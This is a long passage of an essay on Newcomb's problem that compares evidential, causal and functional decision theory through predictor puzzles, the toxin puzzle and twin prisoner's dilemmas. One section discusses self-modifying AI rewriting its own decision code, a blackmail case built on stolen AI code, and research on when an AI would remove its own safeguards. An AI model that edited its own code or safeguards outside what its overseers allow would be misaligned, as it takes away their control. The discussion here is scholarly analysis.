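She has to accept this even in a game where neither choice dominates. Envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a 90 percent accurate predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10, so Erica takes Y. Chloe takes X and averages $10 less than Y would have given her, while Erica averages $70 less than X would have given her. Chloe therefore wastes less than Erica but goes home with half as much money on average. Erica finds this silly, and many undecided readers will probably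 agree.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed attacks the appeal to opportunities in another way. Harry Frankfurt imagined a controller who would step in if you were about to choose against his wishes, but who never has to. Many philosophers say that you have no opportunity to do otherwise in such a case. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't also excuse two-boxers on the grounds that they had no opportunity to get the million. The argument doesn't work against two-boxers who think you do have certain opportunities in Frankfurt's cases.

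### Cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer

If being rich is a sign of rationality, it should count against EDT whenever its followers do worse. Frank Arntzenius offered a case of this kind in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you are going to win or lose. Over 100 games, the results are:

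| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Red Sox | +$2 in 10 games | −$1 in 90 games | −$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Yankees | +$1 in 90 games | −$2 in 10 games | +$0.70 |

EDT favours the Red Sox whatever the predictor tells you, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. According to Schwarz, CDT favours the Yankees. So followers of EDT steadily lose money while followers of CDT make money.

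In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (2011), Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that an act affects the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. As Schwarz explains Ahmed's position, the return that matters is the one you can foresee on the evidence you have when you choose. By then you know which column of the table you are in, and in each column the Red Sox bet does $1 better.

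Two-boxers can say something very similar about Newcomb's problem. They get $1,000 more than they would by one-boxing, whether the opaque box is full or empty, and they do worse overall only because theirs is nearly always empty. Ahmed can point out that the bettor, unlike the person choosing boxes, knows which column she is in. The dispute between evidentialists and causal theorists is over whether that difference matters.

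Wells designed his own case so that everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You must take the box, either free or for $3,000. A predictor turned a light on if the cheque was inside and she expected you to take the box free, and turned it off if the bill was inside and she expected you to pay. Otherwise she tossed a coin to decide. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

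Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. EDT then gives these values once you have seen the light:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and you pay, she must have expected you to pay. She would then have left the light off if the box held a bill, so it must hold the cheque, and you end up $3,000 ahead after the purchase. If you take the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill.

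An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She can tell beforehand that this would lose her $2,000 a game on average, since half the boxes contain the bill. Taking the box free without looking would make her $1,000 on average before the fee, so she pays the $2,000 fee not to look and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box free and makes $1,000 on average. Their boxes contain the cheque equally often, so the evidentialist can't blame her losses on the contents.

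The evidential decision theorist could blame her losses on being unable to bind herself to take the box for free after looking. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either and still makes money.

Ahmed answers Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that the example can be turned into four different decision problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two players aren't in equivalent situations at the start, because each knows which theory she will follow later and so has different evidence about what she will do. Weatherson doubts that this saves EDT, because in Newcomb's problem, too, a one-boxer thinks she is facing a full box and a two-boxer an empty one. If differences in belief make a comparison unfair, the original taunt is also unfair.

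None of this directly weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't assume EDT. If followers of EDT predictably lose money, his principle is a reason to give up EDT too. Weatherson allows for this possibility. He objects to people who judge each act by its consequences from now on but defend their theory by arguing that it would have been the best one to adopt at the outset. He leaves open whether someone whose theory doesn't judge acts that way could use the argument consistently.

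### Testing decision theories by experiment

Greene thinks such a theory is possible, and that the way to find one is to test decision theories as pharmacologists test drugs. The tests are thought experiments whose results follow from the description of the problem. You choose an independent variable to change, hold everything unrelated constant, and see how much the agents get. You also assume that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, so that neither ignorance nor slow thinking affects the result.

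In Newcomb's problem, whether one-boxing or two-boxing does better depends on whether you vary the act or the agent's decision theory. If you vary only the act, the prediction stays the same, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If you vary the decision theory, you have to start the experiment before the prediction, when the theory can still influence it. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then get about $1 million, and the others get about $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks someone who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing.

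Greene doesn't think this vindicates EDT. If both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and of CDT both take everything they see, and the Predictor, foreseeing this, leaves out the million. Agents who follow a theory on which they should leave the $1,000 even then will usually find the million. But his method doesn't imply that people in the smoking lesion problem should give up smoking. Their theory doesn't affect whether they have the gene, so following one that rules out smoking would deprive them of some pleasure without preventing cancer.

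Greene's reason for testing theories instead of acts is close to Yudkowsky's principle. He finds it odd that the more rational of two people should do worse when both have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. But a two-boxer can accept all his results. She can say that his experiment shows which theory you should want to have before the Predictor arrives, while she is asking what to do after it has left.

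The method also has a gap, which Greene acknowledges. If the Predictor made its prediction before you were born, an experiment that varied your theory from birth onwards would not change the prediction. To change it, you would also have to vary whatever produced you, and Greene says that this would no longer be a test of your rationality. The one-box result therefore depends on when the Predictor made its prediction, which is surprising if the rational choice depends only on how well the Predictor can foresee it.

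### Two professors at Newcomb University

Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) shows that both sides can look ridiculous. It begins with Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist who keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets that have scanned his brain and predicted whether he would touch them. If an outlet predicted that he would, it shocks him when he does, and would give him a slightly worse shock if he didn't. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it never shocks him, and plays a pleasant tune if he touches it. Touching is better either way, so he touches every outlet he passes. He gets a shock every time, while children, cats and first-year students leave the outlets alone and are unharmed.

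Professor Evidentia wants to give her visitor a painful shock out of kindness. Last week, a device predicted whether she would do so today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks then. Shocking the visitor now is therefore strong evidence that the total will be one rather than twenty. The visitor remembers what happened last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. If she learned the answer, she would see no point in the shock and wouldn't give it, and the device would have predicted that and given the visitor twenty shocks.

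The visitor calls both professors irrational. Yet the two situations have the same structure, and hardly any decision theorist defends a theory on which both professors are irrational. Yudkowsky's test doesn't fully support the visitor either. It counts against Causey but seems to favour Evidentia, since people whose hosts shock them get far fewer shocks in total.

Elga thinks our intuitions are wrong in at least one of the cases, perhaps because we don't fully believe the story. It is hard to picture Causey's outlets without half-thinking that they are ordinary, and touching an ordinary outlet would be silly on either theory. He concludes that each side must not only present an attractive theory but also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. In his essay, Yudkowsky explains very well why one-boxing is tempting, but says much less about why taking the extra $1,000 seems so obviously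 right.

### The disputed premise

Two-boxers can accept that one-boxers end up richer and that the Predictor doesn't care how anyone reasons. They can also accept that you should never envy a mere choice, as long as you compare people who were choosing between the same things. But they reject premise (3), that one-boxers owe their million to their choice alone. Rachel thinks the million was part of Irene's circumstances, while Yudkowsky thinks it was the reward for her choice.

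To decide between them, you need to know when two people count as facing the same choice. Schwarz says they do only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. By that standard, two-boxers always do better. Ahmed says the choice is the same if both people have the same information, which means one-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his standard without assuming what he wants to prove, and thinks no one else can justify theirs without doing so either.

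If Schwarz is right, pointing to the one-boxers' money can't settle the dispute, because you first have to decide whether they deserve credit for it. A one-boxer can defend premise (3) by saying, as Ahmed does, that it is enough for the choice to be evidence that the million is there. Yudkowsky instead argued that you are choosing the output of a procedure, not just a single act.

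## Committing in advance, and machines that can rewrite themselves

If you learn about Newcomb's problem before the Predictor examines you, even under CDT you should arrange to take only one box. Suppose the Predictor will examine you at noon, and in the morning you can sign a contract that will force you to take only the opaque box that afternoon. Signing affects what the Predictor finds, so it will probably cause the million to be in the box. With a 99 percent accurate Predictor, signing has an expected value of $990,000. If you would otherwise take both boxes, not signing has an expected value of $11,000, so under CDT you should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

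By the afternoon the Predictor has filled the boxes, and the contract is costing you $1,000. If someone unexpectedly offers to cancel it for $100, you should accept under CDT. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky describes an agent who pays an assistant to threaten to shoot her if she takes the $1,000, and later pays again to send the assistant away. She makes the second payment even if she believes the Predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty.

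So one-boxing is the best policy judged in advance, but CDT recommends taking both boxes once you face them, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether you should one-box if you can do so without a contract. Most causal theorists say no.

### Preparing to one-box and choosing to one-box

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidentialists. Many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent, where EDT favours taking both boxes. They were impressed that a commitment to one-boxing makes the million likely.

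Schwarz accepts that anyone who can commit before the prediction should do so. By committing he means *binding*, which turns a person's future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan. Someone who has bound herself no longer weighs her options at the boxes, so she makes no decision there. Schwarz therefore thinks a rational agent may end up taking one box because she bound herself earlier, even though nobody can rationally decide to take just one.

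You could also prepare less drastically, by cultivating a disposition to one-box that leaves you free to two-box. A causal theorist can say that cultivating the disposition is rational but acting on it is irrational. This sounds odd, but many people would say something similar about a case the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in 1983.

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account by the morning, and you are free to change your mind after that. Suppose you value the million at 100 and the day of illness at −10:

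| | You had the intention at midnight | You didn't |
|---|---|---|
| You drink the toxin | 90 | −10 |
| You don't drink it | 100 | 0 |

By tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin will make you ill and gain you nothing. You can work this out tonight, and Kavka thought you couldn't intend to do something you knew you would have no reason to do. If he is right, a rational person can't form the intention to drink, and so doesn't get the money.

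In Kavka's puzzle, you get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, and actually drinking it only makes you ill for a day. Most causal theorists think one-boxing is similar, because the disposition is valuable but the act itself loses you $1,000. Kavka's puzzle grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where the contrast between intending and acting is starker. A sincere threat to retaliate might prevent an attack, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only add to the deaths.

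David Gauthier disagreed about the toxin. He thought the rational act was the one that belonged to the best life you could lead, given any commitments you had sincerely made. So if at midnight you intended to drink the toxin, you should drink it. This view lets you collect the money, but it implies that it can be rational to make yourself ill for no further benefit.

The toxin puzzle differs from Newcomb's problem because the billionaire pays for an intention, while the Predictor pays for the act it expects. If you sincerely intended to drink the toxin and then changed your mind, you keep the money. But intending to take one box doesn't help if the Predictor can foresee that you will change your mind.

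### Can you have decided before you knew?

Spohn, who argues that CDT favours one box, thinks most writers confuse a decision with the act it leads to. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he says he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 and accepted the usual answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. He later found that answer self-pitying.

Spohn begins with a version of the toxin puzzle in which a scientist uses a brain scanner to check your intention. If you put off deciding until you are holding the glass, you will decide not to drink. But the scientist has asked you to decide before midnight, and Spohn thinks being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An early decision to drink causes both the scanner reading tonight and the drinking tomorrow. The reward outweighs the illness, so a causal decision theorist should decide to drink and then do it without reconsidering.

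Spohn treats the boxes the same way. If your decision influences both the prediction and your later act, deciding to one-box helps put the million in the box, without any backward causation. Eells's argument that self-knowledge removes the correlation doesn't apply, because here the decision influences the prediction whether or not you know what you have decided.

He compares this with a variation on the smoking lesion in which the desire to smoke directly causes cancer, whether or not you smoke. In that case you should avoid having the desire if you can, and a rational person without it won't smoke.

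The obvious objection is that in the standard problem you start deliberating only after the Predictor has finished. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and only discover this at the boxes. In the same way, you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if you have never thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

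Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair it by treating a decision as a long process that begins when the Predictor interviews you and ends when you take the boxes. The stages form one process because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but golfers who plan to leave it out hit the ball badly. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop swinging as soon as she has hit the ball, because the rest of the swing can't affect a ball already in flight, but she would then play one bad shot after another.

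Suppose a contestant falls ill after her interview and a friend takes her place. Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes, because the Predictor has never examined her. They object that the dominance argument treats the friend and the original contestant alike, although only the contestant's psychology influenced the prediction.

The golf example shows that you shouldn't plan to stop your swing early. But suppose the ball is already flying well when the golfer feels a sudden pain in her shoulder. She should stop if she can, and two-boxers think you are in her position once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Viger and colleagues would say that the Predictor would have noticed if you were the sort of person who stops. But they accept that the final choice only reveals what sort of person you are and doesn't put the million in the box. That makes the choice look like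 evidence again, and causal theorists have already rejected evidence of this kind as a reason to act.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz describes Spohn's proposal as *pre-emptive* binding, in which you make yourself a one-boxer in case you ever face the problem. The disposition would probably make you rich if you did, but Schwarz argues that it could hurt you in other situations, even though it might seem to make no difference there. His example is a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to detect what you would do in the *original* problem. She has put the million in the opaque box if she concluded that you would take both boxes there, and left it empty if she concluded that you would take only one.

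Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people committed to one-boxing in the original problem. If the demon makes no mistakes, committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. If she and the Predictor are each 99 percent accurate, being disposed to one-box gains you $979,000 on average in the original and loses you $980,000 in the Revenge. Committing to one-boxing in advance therefore pays only if you are more likely to face the original than the Revenge, and Schwarz sees no reason to think you are.

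A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that people constantly offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb-like problems at all. Rewards for trustworthiness are surely more common than vengeful demons, but the case for committing in advance then depends on what the world happens to be like, whereas Spohn needs people to be committed one-boxers simply because they are rational.

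### What a causal agent would turn itself into

People can rarely bind themselves just by deciding to, but a computer program that can edit its own code might be able to. Suppose an AI follows CDT and expects to meet predictors who will examine its code. Changing the code would change what they find, so under CDT it should rewrite itself to take one box. Yudkowsky adds that it wouldn't need to know which Newcomb-like problems it would face. It could install a general rule for situations where others predict its choices from what they learn about the new code.

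He concludes that if an AI that starts with CDT would soon replace it, its designers should ask what rule it would settle on and whether they want that rule. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had already argued for his own theory partly by considering what causal and evidential agents would choose to become.

Yudkowsky also takes the rewriting as a sign that CDT isn't the correct theory of rational choice. Causal theorists need one theory of rational decisions and another of the "irrational" rules that rational agents would install in themselves. He prefers a single theory that an agent would want to follow both now and later. He compares the causal agent to someone who pays a dollar to throw a switch and another dollar to throw it back. Behavioural economists regard this as irrational when the person has learned nothing new in between.

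He concedes that stability isn't enough. "Always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" is also a stable rule, because an agent following it would choose Alphabetical Decision Theory over its rivals. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that agents who follow his theory win more often. A causal theorist can accept that an AI should rewrite itself but deny that this shows the new rule is correct, just as becoming someone who would drink the toxin might benefit you without making it rational to drink it.

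### The predictor who looked at 6:55

The agent only partly repairs itself. Suppose that at 7:00 it becomes able to edit its code, and it knows it will play two games at 9:00. One predictor copied its code at 6:55, and another will copy it at 7:05. Both are 99 percent accurate and will fill their boxes at 8:00.

| When the predictor copies the code | What the agent makes itself do | Average winnings |
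|---|---|---|
| 6:55 | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| 7:05 | Take one box | $990,000 |

The 7:05 predictor will see the code the agent writes at 7:00, so a rule of one-boxing against that predictor causes the million to be there. The 6:55 predictor already has a copy of the old code, which nothing the agent does at 7:00 can change, even though nobody has filled the boxes yet. The agent therefore writes an exception for the 6:55 predictor into its new rule, because taking both boxes there gains it $1,000 whatever that predictor concludes.

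An agent that follows CDT will write the exception even though it knows that a predictor with the old code can work this out and will leave the opaque box empty. The agent compares writing the exception with leaving it out while holding the prediction fixed, and on that comparison leaving it out loses $1,000.

Yudkowsky stresses that the difference isn't in what the predictors know, since each expects the agent to arrive with the code it will actually have at 9:00. Writers on the subject call the resulting program Son-of-CDT, and Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the program gives the moment of its own creation a "magical significance".

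*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) derives the same limit from a twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Under CDT, an agent that can edit itself before being copied should make itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1.

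If the agent can edit itself only after it has been copied, it should remain a defector, because its edit has no effect on the twin. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an outsider who could reprogram just one of the two should make it defect. But they think the agent's own position is different, because its twin will make the same decision about editing itself.

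The agent would not finish the repair later, either. After rewriting itself at 7:00, it will keep choosing whatever a causal calculation made at 7:00 would have favored. The exception is correct by that standard, so the agent has no reason to remove it.

### Blackmail with stolen code

Soares and Fallenstein argue that anyone who has the agent's original code could exploit this exception. In their example, a dishonourable but truthful researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the AI perfectly from its code and, being cautious, will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay.

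If the AI can edit itself before the researcher gets its code, under CDT it should make itself refuse all such demands. The researcher will see this and leave the AI alone. But if the researcher already has the original code when the AI can edit itself, the AI will treat that copy as a separate agent whose choices it can't affect. If the researcher expects payment on the basis of that copy, the virus is coming anyway, and a policy of refusing would turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. So the AI doesn't adopt the policy, the researcher foresees this, and the AI pays.

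Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the AI would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from fixing the flaw if it is sure the copy would also stay unchanged.

### Is the exception a defect?

By CDT's standards, it isn't. At 7:00 the agent can't affect what somebody copied at 6:55, just as a person standing at the boxes can't affect what is in them. A causal theorist who takes both boxes herself should want an AI in this position to write the exception. If 7:00 looks like an arbitrary dividing line, she can reply that every choice happens at some time and can only affect what comes later.

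That is a good defence of what the agent does at 7:00, but the agent that plays at 9:00 is harder to defend. By then it can't influence what is in either opaque box, yet it leaves $1,000 behind in one game and takes the $1,000 in the other. It follows neither CDT nor Yudkowsky's theory. The causal theorist has to regard it as a useful device that no longer chooses rationally.

She could add that every theory has trouble with agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many slices, each half the size of the one before. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many slices she loses 10. Each additional slice makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself to stop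 after a hundred slices, she would get nearly all the apple without the loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the fault is in her situation, not the theory she follows.

Meacham shows that this excuse helps EDT more than CDT. Evidentialists who can bind themselves no longer lose money when both boxes are transparent or when they bet on the Yankees and the Red Sox. But if the Predictor made its forecast before you were born, binding yourself can't affect it, and under CDT you should still take both boxes. (He also rejects the excuse itself, partly because we want a theory to advise people who can't bind themselves.)

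Designers can avoid part of this dispute because they act before the AI does. Suppose a programmer who accepts CDT is writing the code at 6:00. Her code will affect the copy that a predictor takes at 6:55, so by her own theory she should make the AI one-box against that predictor. If she instead installs plain CDT and lets the AI repair itself at 7:00, its average winnings in that game fall from $990,000 to $11,000. She would still want an exception for anyone who had predicted her own choices before 6:00, but she and Yudkowsky can agree that she shouldn't leave the repair to the AI.

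Soares and Fallenstein reach the same practical conclusion. They argue that a system approximating CDT would not arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure by editing itself, and that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. Programmers therefore can't leave questions of decision theory to an intelligent system, even though it would want to improve its own way of deciding. Giving an advanced AI the right goals is not enough, because its designers must also choose how it works out what would happen if it acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that testing can't replace this theoretical work, because a system more intelligent than its programmers may meet situations they never imagined.

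Their idealised agents know everything relevant about the world and evaluate every possible act, which no real system does. The argument applies to a real AI only to the extent that its choices resemble CDT's, and experiments are needed to find out how closely those of current language models do. More recent work examines the more general question of which features of an agent would survive if it could modify itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies when a system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards, considering several theories in which agents choose policies.

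Choosing a policy means deciding in advance how to respond to each thing you might observe, and then sticking to it. Soares and Fallenstein recommend this as part of the solution. An AI that did this would refuse to pay the blackmailer even after seeing the virus, if the researcher had obtained its current code. It would still pay if the researcher had worked from an older copy, because it would treat the copy's choices as independent of its own. To fix that, they propose that an agent imagine changing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, instead of changing only its own physical act. They add that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to make this idea precise.

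## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a procedure

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. If the one near you shows 7336, you can be almost certain that the other does too, even though no signal has passed between them. If the near calculator were working properly but showed 3159, most people would say the far one would also show 3159, because a working calculator could only show that number if the sum came to 3159.

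Yudkowsky and Soares use these calculators to explain how you can one-box without believing that your choice affects the past. An accurate Predictor forecasts your choice by building a model of you, perhaps a computer simulation or a page of notes, and working out what you will do with the boxes. Your deliberation computes the same function as the model, so its answer will match the model's. You should therefore choose as if you were determining the function's output, not just your own physical action.

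Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, both *subjunctively depend* on it. This is more than a correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green. Subjunctive dependence is also broader than causation, since aliens who discovered arithmetic without any contact with us would build calculators that agreed with ours. Calculators sometimes malfunction, and a 99 percent accurate Predictor gets one forecast in a hundred wrong, but such errors only weaken the dependence and don't remove it.

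### From TDT to FDT

In his 1969 paper, Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they ignore dominance in Newcomb's problem but follow it in cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky took up this challenge in 2010. He replaced smoking with chewing gum, because everyone knows that smoking causes cancer and this might distort their answers. In his example, a gene gives people both a taste for gum and a fatal throat disease, while the gum itself protects them slightly. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die of the disease and 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent, so chewing is obviously the right choice whether or not you have the gene.

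Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick begins with precommitment. A causal decision theorist who would commit in advance to taking one box would not commit to avoiding gum, because avoiding gum wouldn't remove the gene. So Newcomb's Problem and the gum problem differ even by CDT's standards. Yudkowsky and Soares say they differ because the Predictor, unlike the gene, reasons about your decision.

TDT builds this difference into causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky added points for the results of abstract computations. For example, the sum of 6288 and 1048 gets its own point, with an arrow to each calculator. Your decision is also the result of a computation, with arrows to your act and to the Predictor's forecast. An agent who chooses as if she were determining that result takes one box and chews gum. She also cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against someone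 who reasons as she does, which Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality.

FDT keeps this central idea. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2020 paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, describes FDT as the successor to TDT and a generalisation of "updateless decision theory", which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In Dai's approach, you choose a policy without first updating on what you have observed. This matters when you can see something that depended on a forecast of your choice, such as the contents of a transparent box. FDT's most disputed answers come from such cases.

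### Three formulas

All three theories have you imagine choosing each option, calculate the expected value of the world you have imagined, and pick the option with the highest value. They disagree about how to do the imagining. Write E(V | …) for the expected value given whatever follows the bar, a for an option, and x for what you have observed. You should choose the a that maximises:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Observation = x)

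CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To carry out do(Act = a), you set your act to a in a causal diagram, cut the arrows leading into it, and recalculate only what the act affects.

In the FDT formula, you perform the same operation on the output of your decision procedure. P stands for your probabilities and G for your diagram of what depends on what, which must include mathematical dependence as well as causation. FDT(P, G, x) is what the procedure outputs when given P, G and x. The formula for FDT therefore contains FDT, but it isn't viciously circular. You can refer to your procedure's output before you know what it is, just as you can refer to "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before you add the numbers.

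| | What changes with the option you imagine | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Your act and everything correlated with it | Only what is uncorrelated with your act |
| CDT | Your act and its effects | Everything else, including the prediction |
| FDT | Your procedure's output and everything that depends on it, including the prediction | Everything else, including your genes |

If your act causes everything it is correlated with, as in the example of the student deciding whether to study, the three theories agree.

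### Newcomb's problem

Suppose the Predictor is 99 percent accurate. If your procedure outputs "one box", you take one box, and there is a 0.99 probability that the Predictor foresaw this and put the million in it. The expected value is therefore $990,000.

If the procedure outputs "two boxes", the million is there with probability 0.01, and the expected value is only $11,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking one box.

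These are the same figures that EDT gives, but the reasons differ. The probability of the million changes under EDT because your act is evidence about the forecast, whereas under FDT it changes because the forecast depends on the output you are imagining.

If you settle on one box and then change your mind, the change is part of the same procedure. Suppose you reason that, having settled on one box, you can be 99 percent sure the million is there, and so you take both. The Predictor would probably have foreseen this, and the value would again be $11,000.

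The dominance argument compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is like imagining that a working calculator adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 3159, while the sum is still 7336. They also point out that if you define dominance using FDT's way of imagining alternatives, taking both boxes no longer dominates.

A two-boxer can answer that it is possible to take both boxes and find the million, since this happens to one two-boxer in a hundred. FDT accounts for this outcome by giving it a probability of 0.01. But on FDT you can't aim to be the exception, because nothing you decide makes an error more likely.

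Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT's way of imagining alternatives looks worst when the predictor never errs. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted where the man will be. The man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Under FDT he should stay, because Death will find him in either city and staying saves the $1,000. Under CDT he can't settle on an answer, because whichever city he expects to be in, he should expect Death there and choose the other.

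Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting it choose the city would give him a 50 percent chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a man following CDT would refuse, because he treats Death's location as independent of his own choice. He therefore values his better option as if it already gave him at least a 50 percent chance, even though he knows he is certain to die without the coin.

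### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion, your genes don't depend on the output of your decision procedure, so you hold them fixed. With the earlier figures and a 50 percent risk of cancer, the output "smoke" is worth −490 and "don't smoke" is worth −500, as under CDT, so FDT also recommends smoking.

This leaves out how the gene makes people smoke. The gene can't alter the output of a mathematical function, so it must affect which function a person runs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's more careful version, people with the gene have preferences that favour smoking, and people without it have preferences slightly against smoking. You don't know which preferences you have, and the output of the smoking-lover's procedure affects what you do only if you are running that procedure. If you think there is a 50 percent chance that you are, smoking is ahead by 5 instead of 10. The chance that you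 have the gene is the same whatever the output.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion problem is too confused to be worth keeping. If everyone followed EDT and therefore avoided smoking, smoking would not be correlated with the gene. An evidentialist who believes in the correlation must, without knowing it, live among people who decide differently from her.

Defenders of FDT prefer to argue against EDT with a case called XOR blackmail. You may have termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor writes to ask you for $1,000, explaining that she sends the letter if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't. Once you have the letter, paying is proof that you have no termites, so under EDT you should pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because your procedure's response to the letter affects when you get letters but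 not whether you have termites. If t is the probability of termites, a policy of paying costs you (1 − t) × $1,000 more on average than a policy of refusing, and prevents no damage. Even an evidentialist who knew her own mind perfectly would pay, so the tickle defence doesn't help her.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

You are playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You can't communicate, and each of you cares only about your own payoff:

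| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that your twin cooperates. Under CDT, your choice doesn't affect q. Cooperating is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so both of you defect and get 0.

Under FDT, you compare the results of each output your decision procedure could give. Your twin runs the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate", you both cooperate and you get 1. If it outputs "defect", you both defect and you get 0. You should therefore cooperate. Under EDT, you should also cooperate, because doing so is excellent evidence that your twin will cooperate.

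Lewis showed in 1979 that this game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Your twin's cooperation corresponds to the $1 million, and the extra 1 you gain by defecting corresponds to the $1,000, so a consistent two-boxer should defect.

The argument for cooperating is clearest if you and your twin are copies of a deterministic computer program, which always does the same thing when given the same input. Suppose you both receive the same input in distant rooms. If you raise an arm, so does your copy. You could not behave differently from your copy even if someone offered you a fortune to do it. So two of the four results in the table are impossible, and you will get 1 if you cooperate and 0 if you defect. Yet a causal decision theorist who is 99 percent sure that her copy will defect values cooperating at −0.98, although she knows that anyone in her position who cooperates gets 1.

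An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and plays the prisoner's dilemma against her copy can argue that the copy's choice was fixed when somebody made the copy. But she is a deterministic program too, so her own choice was fixed at the same time. If that doesn't stop her from choosing, it is hard to see why it should make her copy's choice irrelevant. She might answer that her deliberation causes her own act but not her copy's. This position is coherent, but it requires her to defect while knowing that defecting guarantees the worse of the two possible results. Being unsure which of the two copies she is wouldn't help her, because under CDT each does better by defecting.

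The argument doesn't require perfect copies. If the rooms were slightly different colours, the two of you would still be very likely to make the same choice. The argument is evidence against CDT, but it doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent post on the AI Alignment Forum, has a related example without any conflict of interest. Somebody runs three identical simulations of you, each of which can press a button. You get $1,000 if at least two of them press, and lose $1 for each one that does. If all three press, you are $997 ahead. Under CDT, you should press only if there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that exactly one of the others will. Identical deterministic copies always make the same choice, so that chance is zero, and you don't press and get nothing.

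### If the function had a different output

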